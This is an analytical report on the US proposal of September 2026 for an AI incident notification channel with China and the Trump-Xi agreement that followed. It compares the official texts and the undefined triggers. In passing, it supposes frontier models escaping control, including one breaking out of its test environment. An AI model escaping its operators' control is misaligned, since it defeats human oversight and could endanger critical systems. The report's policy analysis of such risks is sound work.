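# The US proposal to China for an AI incident notification mechanism, September 2026

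## How AI came onto the agenda between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and since 2023 their governments have tried, with long interruptions, to discuss the dangers. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that Washington had proposed a notification mechanism to Beijing, under which each government would tell the other about AI incidents that affect national security. Within the week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

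This report uses "AI incident" to mean an event in which an AI system, or someone using one, causes or threatens serious harm, because the texts the two governments have published do not define the term. A notification mechanism also needs a trigger, the condition that obliges or entitles a government to send a notification, and a point of contact, the named office or official who sends and receives notifications and must answer them. In September 2026, the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its official term for AI. The term does not mean AI beyond human ability. Washington therefore calls the regular government talks on AI the SI Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

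### What each government fears

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Officials often call these models "open source". The leading American companies mostly sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Chinese developers release almost all of their models with open weights because they want them embedded in technology at home and abroad. This creates a security problem, since a developer loses control of an open-weight model on release. Users can alter it, including its safeguards, without the developer knowing.

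The two countries' best models are close in ability. On Arena, a widely used ranking, the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). A month later an American model, Claude Mythos, changed the tone of the discussion. On 7 April its developer, Anthropic, announced that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, use Mythos to make their own systems more secure. None was Chinese, MacCarthy and Schonander note, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

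Beijing at first saw Mythos as American hype or a pretext to shut China out. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society describes how that scepticism gave way to a more specific worry that American firms might develop powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed. Chen (2026) reports in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that an anonymous source told Reuters US officials feared a future Chinese model with Mythos's capacity for cyberattacks. The officials also wanted to raise distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of a stronger one, which they say Chinese firms use to copy American work.

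Other dangers come from third parties. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported alarm among officials that criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. Some dangers are accidental. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, explains why an accident inside one country might matter to the other. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, imagines an AI system that issues a false warning or takes a cyber action its operators did not intend. The other government, which has little time or information and already distrusts the sender, may well mistake the malfunction for an attack and retaliate. This is the simplest case for notification, and it holds even between governments that do not want to cooperate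 on anything else.

### One meeting in Geneva

Xi and President Joe Biden first agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) devotes one sentence to AI, recording that both leaders saw a need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the agreement in a separate item, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

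The talks took place six months later, on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Afterwards each government issued its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) mentions concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In its summary, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and protested against US restrictions on Chinese AI. The two sides agreed that AI carries risks. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), they made no concrete decisions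 and issued no joint statement. Neither government's summary mentions a contact office, an emergency procedure or a date for a second round.

MacCarthy and Schonander say the conversation drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The attendance lists only partly support this. A diplomat led the Chinese side, but it also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. A simpler explanation is that Beijing had a grievance about chips and used the meeting to air it, which it might have done whoever attended.

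Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that Center had held survived the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, AI appeared among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, but no talks followed.

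### From the Beijing meeting to "shared risks"

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A week earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that both governments were considering an official AI dialogue under Bessent. It would cover frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. On 14 May, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Lawder's report of the interview, Bessent also said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in the technology.

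The White House published the official American account, its *Fact Sheet* (2026), three days later. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, commitments on rare earths and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. It does not mention AI. Neither board was an obvious place to discuss AI, and Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, reads the Board of Trade's limit to "non-sensitive goods" as a sign that the hardest questions, including AI, would stay outside it. China confirmed the agreement on AI on 19 May. According to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), a spokesman answering a Chinese broadcaster's question said that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". The public record of the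 agreement consisted of that sentence, Bessent's interview, and a remark by Trump on the journey home about possibly working together on guardrails.

Bessent had said that meetings could start within four to eight weeks, but they did not. On 21 July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. Four of them said that Bessent would lead for the United States. *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (Chen, 2026) also described what analysts took to be Beijing's priorities: Mythos, American control over the release of future frontier models, and possible US restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Chinese officials had not yet decided whom to send. One source said they wanted technical rather than political discussions.

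The two governments prepared for Xi's visit through their trade channel. On 30 July Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke by video for more than an hour with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, as Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported. By early September a draft agenda for the AI talks was circulating. Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and it had floated the idea that American and Chinese AI laboratories should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. This was the closest idea in the preparations to the later New York proposal, but it would have made companies responsible rather than governments. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, took American ideas to Chinese counterparts to gauge their reaction.

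It remained unclear whether a meeting would take place at all. One version of the Reuters story of 4 September cites a Treasury spokesperson as saying that Chen was wrong and no meeting was planned, while in another the Treasury suggested October. The uncertainty ended twelve days later, when Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that the United States was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks" and on preventing a split between the two countries' AI systems. He expected to cover both open-weight and closed models. Bessent was due to meet He Lifeng in New York that weekend. Reuters's sources had described a dialogue devoted entirely to AI, but AI was now one subject of a meeting that also covered trade and rare earths.

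### Why trade negotiators ran the talks

The trade channel was working, while the Geneva channel had been inactive for two years. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) points out that the two trade teams had relatively frequent and stable contact after many rounds of tariff negotiations. A senior American official gave Curi and Caputo much the same reason, saying that Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China". David Sacks, who had coordinated AI policy in the White House, had also left a gap in Washington when he moved to an advisory role in March 2026. Bessent was already involved in AI issues. His department was working with the 11 largest US banks to repair the kind of weaknesses that Mythos had exposed, and he had helped to calm a quarrel between Anthropic and the administration.

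Beijing's choice was less settled. He Lifeng was Bessent's counterpart by protocol, but Chen's sources named Ding Xuexiang as an alternative. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body, and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors.

The Fudan researchers expected the trade teams to pull the dialogue towards trade-related questions, above all export controls. Having trade negotiators involved has advantages, because they meet often, work to the timetable of presidential summits, and can offer something in return for a concession. But they are likely to neglect the military side. Bessent's account of the protocol in May covered only one of the three subjects in the *Journal*'s report, misuse by non-state actors. The second Fudan analysis argues that this framing steered the dialogue away from military competition between the two states and towards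 a threat that both could comfortably condemn.

The other weakness is expertise. Xiao describes a gap between the people who understand frontier models, who work mostly in companies and universities, and the governments that have the power to manage a national crisis. A channel run from a finance ministry does little to close that gap, because the officials who would have to recognise an AI incident and act on it within hours mostly work elsewhere.

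Specialists also disagree about whether AI safety and chips should be discussed together. MacCarthy and Schonander want them kept strictly separate, so that neither government can treat a safety measure as a concession to trade away. The Fudan researchers see chips as the most practical test of whether either side is sincere. Separating the two subjects would make the channel more durable, since an arrangement for reporting accidents is of little use if it lapses with every new export rule. But the separation would be hard to maintain because the same officials handle both.

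### The two starting positions

A week before the New York meeting, Trump, speaking in Ireland, disagreed with Amodei's recent call for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had agreed with Amodei. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible but named none. He had already signed an executive order in June for voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but by September his administration had not published the criteria.

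The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in June that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States over the same period. Carnegie does not claim that the rules caused this, but the comparison weakens the argument that regulating AI gives China the lead. It has less force against Trump's objection to a slowdown, because vetting a model before release is different from agreeing to build the next one later.

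Beijing did not want a slowdown either. In mid-September its Foreign Ministry responded to the American executives by warning against "fear-mongering". In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi had called for AI to be kept under human control through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also demanded access to AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Xi presented China as the champion of open-source AI and promised training for developing countries. He also criticised nations that put their own security above that of others, which listeners took as a reference to US chip controls. A month earlier, a ministry spokeswoman had said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

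Beijing wants that access on its own terms. Around the time of the May meeting, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none. American rules required that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing, and the Fudan researchers describe Chinese fears that someone might tamper with them on the way. Xiao complains that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the AI dialogue, which left the Americans to propose most of the items.

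Because both governments opposed slowing down, an agreement to limit frontier models was out of reach. Garekar (2026) went further in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judging on 15 September that global cooperation looked unlikely before a major incident. That was probably too pessimistic about smaller kinds of cooperation. Governments can tell a rival about an accident without slowing development, and specialists on both sides had already suggested versions of this. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the two governments might commit to contacting each other between scheduled meetings when something urgent happened. On 3 September, Xiao proposed that they start with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and build a fuller crisis mechanism later.

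## The proposal made in New York

Seventeen days after Xiao's article appeared, the US proposed an idea of this kind to China. Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng, accompanied by China's trade negotiator Li Chenggang, on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the bank lent the negotiators space because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close much of midtown. The bank took no part in the talks.

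Over the previous 16 months, Bessent, Greer and the vice premier had met in several European and Asian cities to prepare agreements for their presidents. *US Treasury’s Bessent, China’s He to launch talks on AI, trade* (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026) lists the main subjects for New York as a trade truce close to expiry, Chinese deliveries of rare earths, and guardrails for AI after reports of serious security breaches involving AI models. The session was due to begin at about 10.30 a.m. and last all day. Beforehand, Bessent said he looked forward to "focused, fulsome and constructive talks", according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Lower-ranking officials continued the talks into Monday.

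### Bessent's statement

That evening, Bessent and Greer told reporters in the lobby of the bank what they had discussed. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him explaining the proposal by saying, "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats." He compared AI to any other cross-border activity and said the two leading powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

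Mueller (2026) reported in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, for the news site Semafor, that the two delegations had also discussed setting up a formal dialogue on AI. This idea was less new than the mechanism, since Trump and Xi had agreed to such a dialogue in May, but nothing had come of it over the summer. Bessent said that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". Both ideas then went to the presidents, who were to meet on Thursday 24 September. The News International's *US-China AI talks* (2026) reported that they would consider the mechanism at that meeting.

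According to Stanciuc, Bessent presented the mechanism as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. That made a quick decision possible, because two presidents can approve a channel at a single meeting, while an American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. However, an informal channel is not binding, so either government can stop using it without breaking any law.

Many accounts date the proposal to 21 September because it was already Monday morning in Asia when the news came out. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) appeared in *The Korea Times* at 9.22 a.m. on 21 September in Seoul, which was 8.22 p.m. on 20 September in New York. This short first report says only that the two sides had agreed to meet again and that Bessent gave no further details. An hour later, *The Jakarta Post* published a longer Reuters story,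 Lawder and Slodkowski's *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier* (2026), which is also dated Monday although it was still Sunday evening in New York.

Bessent's comparison with other cross-border activity partly fits AI. A flaw in a widely used model, or a cyberattack by an AI system, can do damage far from the country where it began, as a flood or an epidemic can. But a government upstream cannot hide a flood for long, so it loses little by giving a warning. An accident inside an AI laboratory may leave no trace abroad, and a government that reports it gives a rival information the rival might never have found. Common threats therefore give each government more reason to want warnings than to send them, and Bessent did not say what would persuade either government to send them.

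He also described the two countries as the "No. 1" and "No. 2" AI powers. The ranking was consistent with his statement in May that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead.

### What he did not specify

Bessent publicly described the mechanism in about one sentence. He did not say what would trigger a notification, who the point of contact would be, or whether there would be a deadline for sending a notification or a duty to answer one.

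The only indication of what would trigger a notification was the phrase "national security", and reporters paraphrased it differently. The Associated Press wrote of incidents that "could affect" national security, Stanciuc of incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Suppose that engineers at an American laboratory discover that a model has broken out of its test environment and shut it down before it does any damage. Washington would probably have to tell Beijing under the AP's wording, but under Stanciuc's it could decide that the incident didn't qualify.

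Bessent also did not say whose national security counts. A fault in an American model might endanger Chinese power stations without threatening the United States. If each government reports only what threatens itself, the channel will not carry the warnings that would help the other side most.

Bessent also did not say whether the mechanism covers what governments do themselves. A cyberattack that one government runs with AI against the other would affect national security, but no government would announce it in advance. The mechanism could therefore deal only with accidents and with misuse by third parties. Accidents with military systems would be the hardest of these to handle, because they are the most likely to look like attacks and the ones armed forces are least willing to discuss. Bessent is a finance minister, and he gave no sign in his statement that either country's military had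 taken part in the conversation.

Bessent did not name an office on either side as the point of contact. The choice matters because the officials in New York were trade negotiators. If an American company reported a runaway model overnight, someone in Washington would have to judge whether it was serious, decide whether to tell Beijing, and know whom to call.

How quickly a notification must arrive depends on its purpose. A warning that reaches Beijing after a week can still help Chinese engineers fix a software flaw before criminals find it, but it would be too late to help in Xiao's case, where a malfunction is mistaken for an attack. A single deadline would therefore suit one of these purposes badly.

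Without a duty to answer, a government that sends a notification may hear nothing back, and it then cannot tell whether the other side has understood the message, disbelieves it or has not read it. The recipient may also want to ask whether the danger is over, and the sender could leave that question unanswered.

Some of this vagueness was normal, since Bessent was describing a proposal that the two presidents had yet to consider. He may also have told the vice premier more in private. Stanciuc found on Monday that Chinese officials had not described the mechanism either, so the public knew only its name, its broad subject and two reasons for wanting it.

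### The trade package

Most of what Bessent and Greer announced that evening concerned trade. The Board of Trade, one of the two bodies agreed on in May, was ready to start work. Its task is to negotiate tariff cuts on goods that neither side considers sensitive. Greer said these might include consumer and agricultural goods, energy products and medical devices, but that the two governments were still discussing the list. They did not publish any proposed products or tariff rates.

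The background to the board was the truce that Trump and Xi had reached in Busan in the autumn of 2025. It capped Trump's second-term tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent, and China promised to allow exports of critical minerals again. By September 2026 both commitments were under strain. The US Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency law, and his administration was rebuilding them on other legal grounds, including a 12.5 percent duty on Chinese goods over alleged forced labour. On the Friday before the talks, a senior American official told reporters that China's deliveries of minerals had not been "up to par". The truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were both due to expire on 10 November.

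The AI proposal had no such deadline. If the negotiators failed to extend the truce, tariffs and mineral shortages would hurt companies in both countries within weeks, while nobody would notice that the notification mechanism had been dropped until there was an incident. Officials with limited time before a summit tend to deal with the more urgent problem, which is one drawback of discussing AI in a trade negotiation.

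Greer said the talks had left out export controls on AI chips and on the machines that make them, Stanciuc reports. Beijing had pressed for changes to those controls more consistently than for anything else. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the week.

Washington only partly followed MacCarthy and Schonander's recommendation to separate AI safety from chips. It kept chips, its own strongest source of leverage, out of the talks, but not China's. The delegations spent part of the same day on rare earths, which go into the equipment used to make advanced chips. AI safety also remained an item in a trade negotiation. Beijing therefore had a strong reason to ask what it would get in return for accepting a proposal that Washington plainly wanted. A full separation would have moved the AI talks to other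 officials and another date.

The exclusion helped by avoiding another argument over chips, which would probably have taken up the whole day in New York. Such an argument had dominated China's account of the Geneva talks in 2024.

### The Chinese accounts

Chinese officials confirmed that the two sides had talked about AI but did not mention the American proposal. Li Chenggang told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and had included AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had AI in its headline when *China Daily* carried it on 21 September, giving the subject more prominence than most American summaries did that day. The text described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on trade but, as the Associated Press noted, referred to issues "relating to AI" without naming any.

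The silence has at least two plausible explanations. Xi was to arrive in Washington on Wednesday, and Chinese officials would not normally accept or reject an offer publicly before he had dealt with it. They may also have had doubts about the offer. The News International attributes the low level of trust to Beijing's fear of containment, the suspicion that Washington uses security arguments to hold China back. Other governments share a similar fear. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China had launched in July, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". An American proposal without concessions on chips was always likely to meet this objection, even though a notification mechanism does not deny anyone technology.

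Beijing gave more detail on 24 September, when the commerce ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, told a regular press conference that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The press conference took place several hours before Trump and Xi met at the White House, so he was describing the New York talks, not anything the presidents had decided.

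He said the teams had exchanged views and reached several points of consensus on earlier trade commitments, mutual tariff cuts, the new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the arrangement they had worked out in Kuala Lumpur. He then said separately that they had held a dialogue on AI, but he claimed no consensus on it. He again said nothing about the American proposal. He did promise close communication on follow-up work within the trade mechanism, which suggests that Beijing was content, at least for the moment, to leave AI with the vice premier who handled trade.

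### In what sense the dialogue was the first

Some coverage leaves out the spokesman's qualification that this was the first AI dialogue under the bilateral economic consultation mechanism. Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news outlet, keeps it in the headline, but the opening sentence says only that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI. Roytburg's article does the same in English. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) is more precise and includes the qualification.

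The New York talks were the eighth round of the current trade consultations and, by the ministry's count, the first to include a dialogue on AI. American and Chinese officials had already spent a day on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so this was not the first such dialogue between the two countries. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) correctly described the planned meeting as the first under the Trump administration.

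The two governments also differed on whether the AI talks promised in May had begun. Mueller's report describes the AI dialogue as something the delegations discussed setting up, so on the American reading it did not yet exist and still needed a format. The Chinese commerce ministry regarded Sunday's conversation as itself a dialogue. Stanciuc's account of the next steps favours the American reading, since the two sides had agreed to meet again about AI without setting a date, place or format.

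### Headlines and first reactions

The United States proposed the notification mechanism and China had not yet answered, but some headlines attributed the proposal to both countries. *Fortune* ran the Associated Press report as *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), although the report's first sentence states that the United States had made the proposal. The AP's own headline named only the United States. The confusion is understandable, because Bessent and Greer announced the proposal together with joint agreements. The two governments had agreed on Sunday evening to put the Board of Trade into operation and to keep talking about AI.

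George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, made a similar mistake in the most favourable of the early comments. He called the mechanism the "initial outcome" of the talks and said it set a precedent other countries might follow. China had not yet accepted the proposal, so it was not yet an outcome or a precedent. The presidents' agreement later that week made his description more accurate. He also thought it significant that the two sides had agreed to continue the dialogue, and he was right, since they had gone two years without one.

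Before the talks, Anna Ashton, a trade analyst who runs the firm Ashton Intelligence, told Lawder and Slodkowski that she expected some results for show, because a presidential summit was coming, but no breakthrough. She said the status quo was probably the most that either side hoped for. She was speaking about the whole agenda and did not know of the mechanism. Still, the mechanism was well suited to the kind of summit she described, because both governments could announce one without giving anything up.

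Others wanted the two countries to do far more than promise to report accidents. Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted Trump and Xi to reach an international agreement that would ban AI systems able to improve themselves repeatedly and guard against the use of AI for biological or nuclear weapons. But the ban would have required both presidents to restrain their own countries' companies, and Trump had explained over the previous week why he would not do so.

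Roytburg sees a contradiction within the administration. On 22 September, two days after Bessent's announcement, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while his Treasury secretary was offering China a formal channel. The tone differs, but the policies conflict less than they seem to, because a channel between two governments is not a global scheme and would not control what either country builds. This may be why Bessent's proposal was acceptable to Trump.

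The plan that Amodei put to the Security Council on 23 September also included a global system for governments to alert one another to AI incidents, but as the last step. Countries would first make small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify compliance. Sam Altman, speaking at the same session, asked for fast, shared incident reporting.

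Bessent's proposal began with incident notification, which came last in Amodei's. One argument for starting there is that verification between the United States and China could take years to negotiate, and an accident might happen in the meantime. A government can also volunteer a warning without inspectors. The argument against is that the government receiving the warning may struggle to judge whether it is true. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI system had entered a Chinese network by mistake, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it. Without a means of verification, they would have only Washington's word and whatever their own engineers could find.

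## What the two governments agreed in Washington

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on Wednesday 23 September for his first visit there since 2015. Beijing had not yet said publicly what it thought of the American proposal. By the time he left on Friday, he and Trump had agreed to set up an incident channel. The White House announced the agreement that night, and Beijing confirmed it on Saturday. Each government wrote only about fifty words about AI, and their descriptions of the agreement differed slightly.

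### Forecasts and opening positions

Specialists had expected AI to be prominent at the meeting but to produce few results. Worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), although the think tank qualified its headline with "Don't count them out either." On the same day, 14 September, Scott Kennedy and Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) discussed why AI safeguards "could take center stage", in a programme included in CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026). Stan (2026) was more sceptical in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, because the presidents had signed nothing on AI in May and the American chips that Washington had licensed for China were still not being shipped.

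Trump himself lowered expectations early on Thursday, hours before the meeting. He wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", which he said was "China's position also". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), according to the Associated Press report *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), carried by Naharnet. Bloomberg took this to mean that he expected no moves on guardrails at the summit, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

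The Justice Department mostly acts after someone has broken an existing law. It can charge an American who uses AI to rob a bank, but it can do little about a developer in Hangzhou and has no reason to notify Beijing when a model in California causes an incident. Trump's guardrail therefore left open the gap that Bessent had proposed to fill four days earlier. Trump did not mention the proposal, but he could accept it without changing how the US regulates AI.

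He was only partly right about China's position. Beijing did oppose a slowdown, but Xi said in his opening remarks on Thursday that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it "always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump, by contrast, has called the fear that AI threatens humanity a "hoax". An incident channel did not require them to settle that disagreement, because a president who dismisses that fear can still want to know why a Chinese AI system has just entered an American network.

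Several executives whose companies would have to supply the information for such a warning attended the state dinner that evening, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. OpenAI had called that same week for governments and critical infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing national security concerns and newly discovered vulnerabilities.

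### The two texts

The White House published the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), online at 11.29 p.m. on Friday. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI in full. The Chinese text lists eight outcomes, and AI is the seventh. Xinhua published the Chinese original about four hours after the fact sheet, and the official English translation, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on Saturday evening, Beijing time.

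| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list, official English | Chinese list, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | China-US AI dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | "agree on the establishment" | agree to establish |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | AI risks and benefits |
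| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | in November this year |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | communication channel for AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | none | none | none |
| Limit to national security | none | none | none |

The two English texts share so many phrases that one probably draws on the other, or both on a common draft. Xinhua's earlier English report, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), came out three hours before its full translation and uses different wording. It refers to a "next round" instead of a next exchange and, like the Chinese original, doesn't call the communication channel "bilateral". Xinhua's translators seem to have moved closer to the American wording during the day. If they had the American text, they chose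 to keep the remaining differences.

The passages on Iran follow the same pattern. Both governments rejected tolls on international waterways in nearly identical words. But the White House wrote that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, while Beijing wrote that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. Each side apparently accepted common language except where the wording mattered to it.

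The two governments differ on whether the dialogue already exists, which could have practical consequences. The White House says it does, so a government that failed to turn up in November would be breaking off something under way. Beijing says the two sides have agreed to create it, which leaves China more room to bargain over who leads it and how it works. The Chinese wording is slightly awkward because both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. That was presumably the New York meeting, which China's commerce ministry had counted as a first AI dialogue led by He Lifeng and Bessent, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported.

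Washington seems to have accepted that count, since it referred to a next exchange. Neither text makes clear whether the dialogue remains part of the trade consultations, where the ministry had placed it. AI has its own item in the list of outcomes, two places below trade. Beijing may now see the dialogue as a separate body, or it may only have thought that AI deserved its own line in a public announcement.

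The American text says "by" where the Chinese text says "in", so officials could meet in October and still keep the American version of the promise, while the Chinese version fixes the month. Greer seems to have had an earlier meeting in mind. He said on Friday that representatives of the two countries planned to meet again on AI within the next month, according to an Al Jazeera report in ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). The Korea Times nevertheless took the American date to refer to the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi would meet again. If Washington expected a meeting before the summit and Beijing expected one during it, they could easily hold both.

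The date applies only to the dialogue. Neither government gave a date for the incident channel or claimed that it already existed. Both said only that they had agreed "to establish" one. In the Chinese list, the presidents "give instructions" for officials to carry out what the negotiators had agreed on trade, but the AI item contains no such order. Beijing announced a planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately, below the eight items, so the incident channel does not appear to be part of the arrangements between the two militaries.

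### The renaming of AI

The difference between "SI" and "AI" arose because Trump had told the UN General Assembly earlier that week that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its documents. The Korea Times reported that he thought the new term "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". He had first complained about the old name on social media. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) credits him with coining the new term, but researchers had long used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that far exceeds human ability, and Trump extended the term to all AI.

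The White House went further and said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and several other news reports repeated this claim, attributing it to the White House. The Chinese text does not support it. The AI item uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, three times, and the official English translation has "AI" each time. None of the eight items mentions a change of name. Xi also used the term "AI" in his opening remarks, at least in the official English version.

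Trump's account was more modest than the fact sheet. On Friday he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name and that everyone had agreed about it the night before, the night of the state dinner. Xi may well have been polite to his host without committing his government to change its terminology. Beijing kept its existing terms in the document it published the next day.

Beijing had practical reasons to decline. The Chinese translation of "super intelligence", *chaoji zhineng*, is already the usual term for AI beyond human ability. If Chinese officials had adopted it, an agreement about "SI incidents" might seem to cover only machines that do not yet exist. The same problem arises in English for anyone who has not read the administration's definition. If an American official notified Beijing of an "SI incident" at a power company, a Chinese engineer who knew only the technical meaning might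 think that an AI beyond human ability was out of control, when the fault was in a scheduling program. Interpreters who know the history can prevent this misunderstanding, but an emergency channel would work better if both governments used the same term for AI.

The episode also affects how far to trust other statements about the summit. Outsiders could check the claim about the name within hours because Beijing published its own text, but they would have no way to check either government's account of private understandings about how the channel would work.

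### What both texts leave out

In New York, Bessent had spoken of incidents that affect national security. That limit was gone by the end of the week, and neither government replaced it. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

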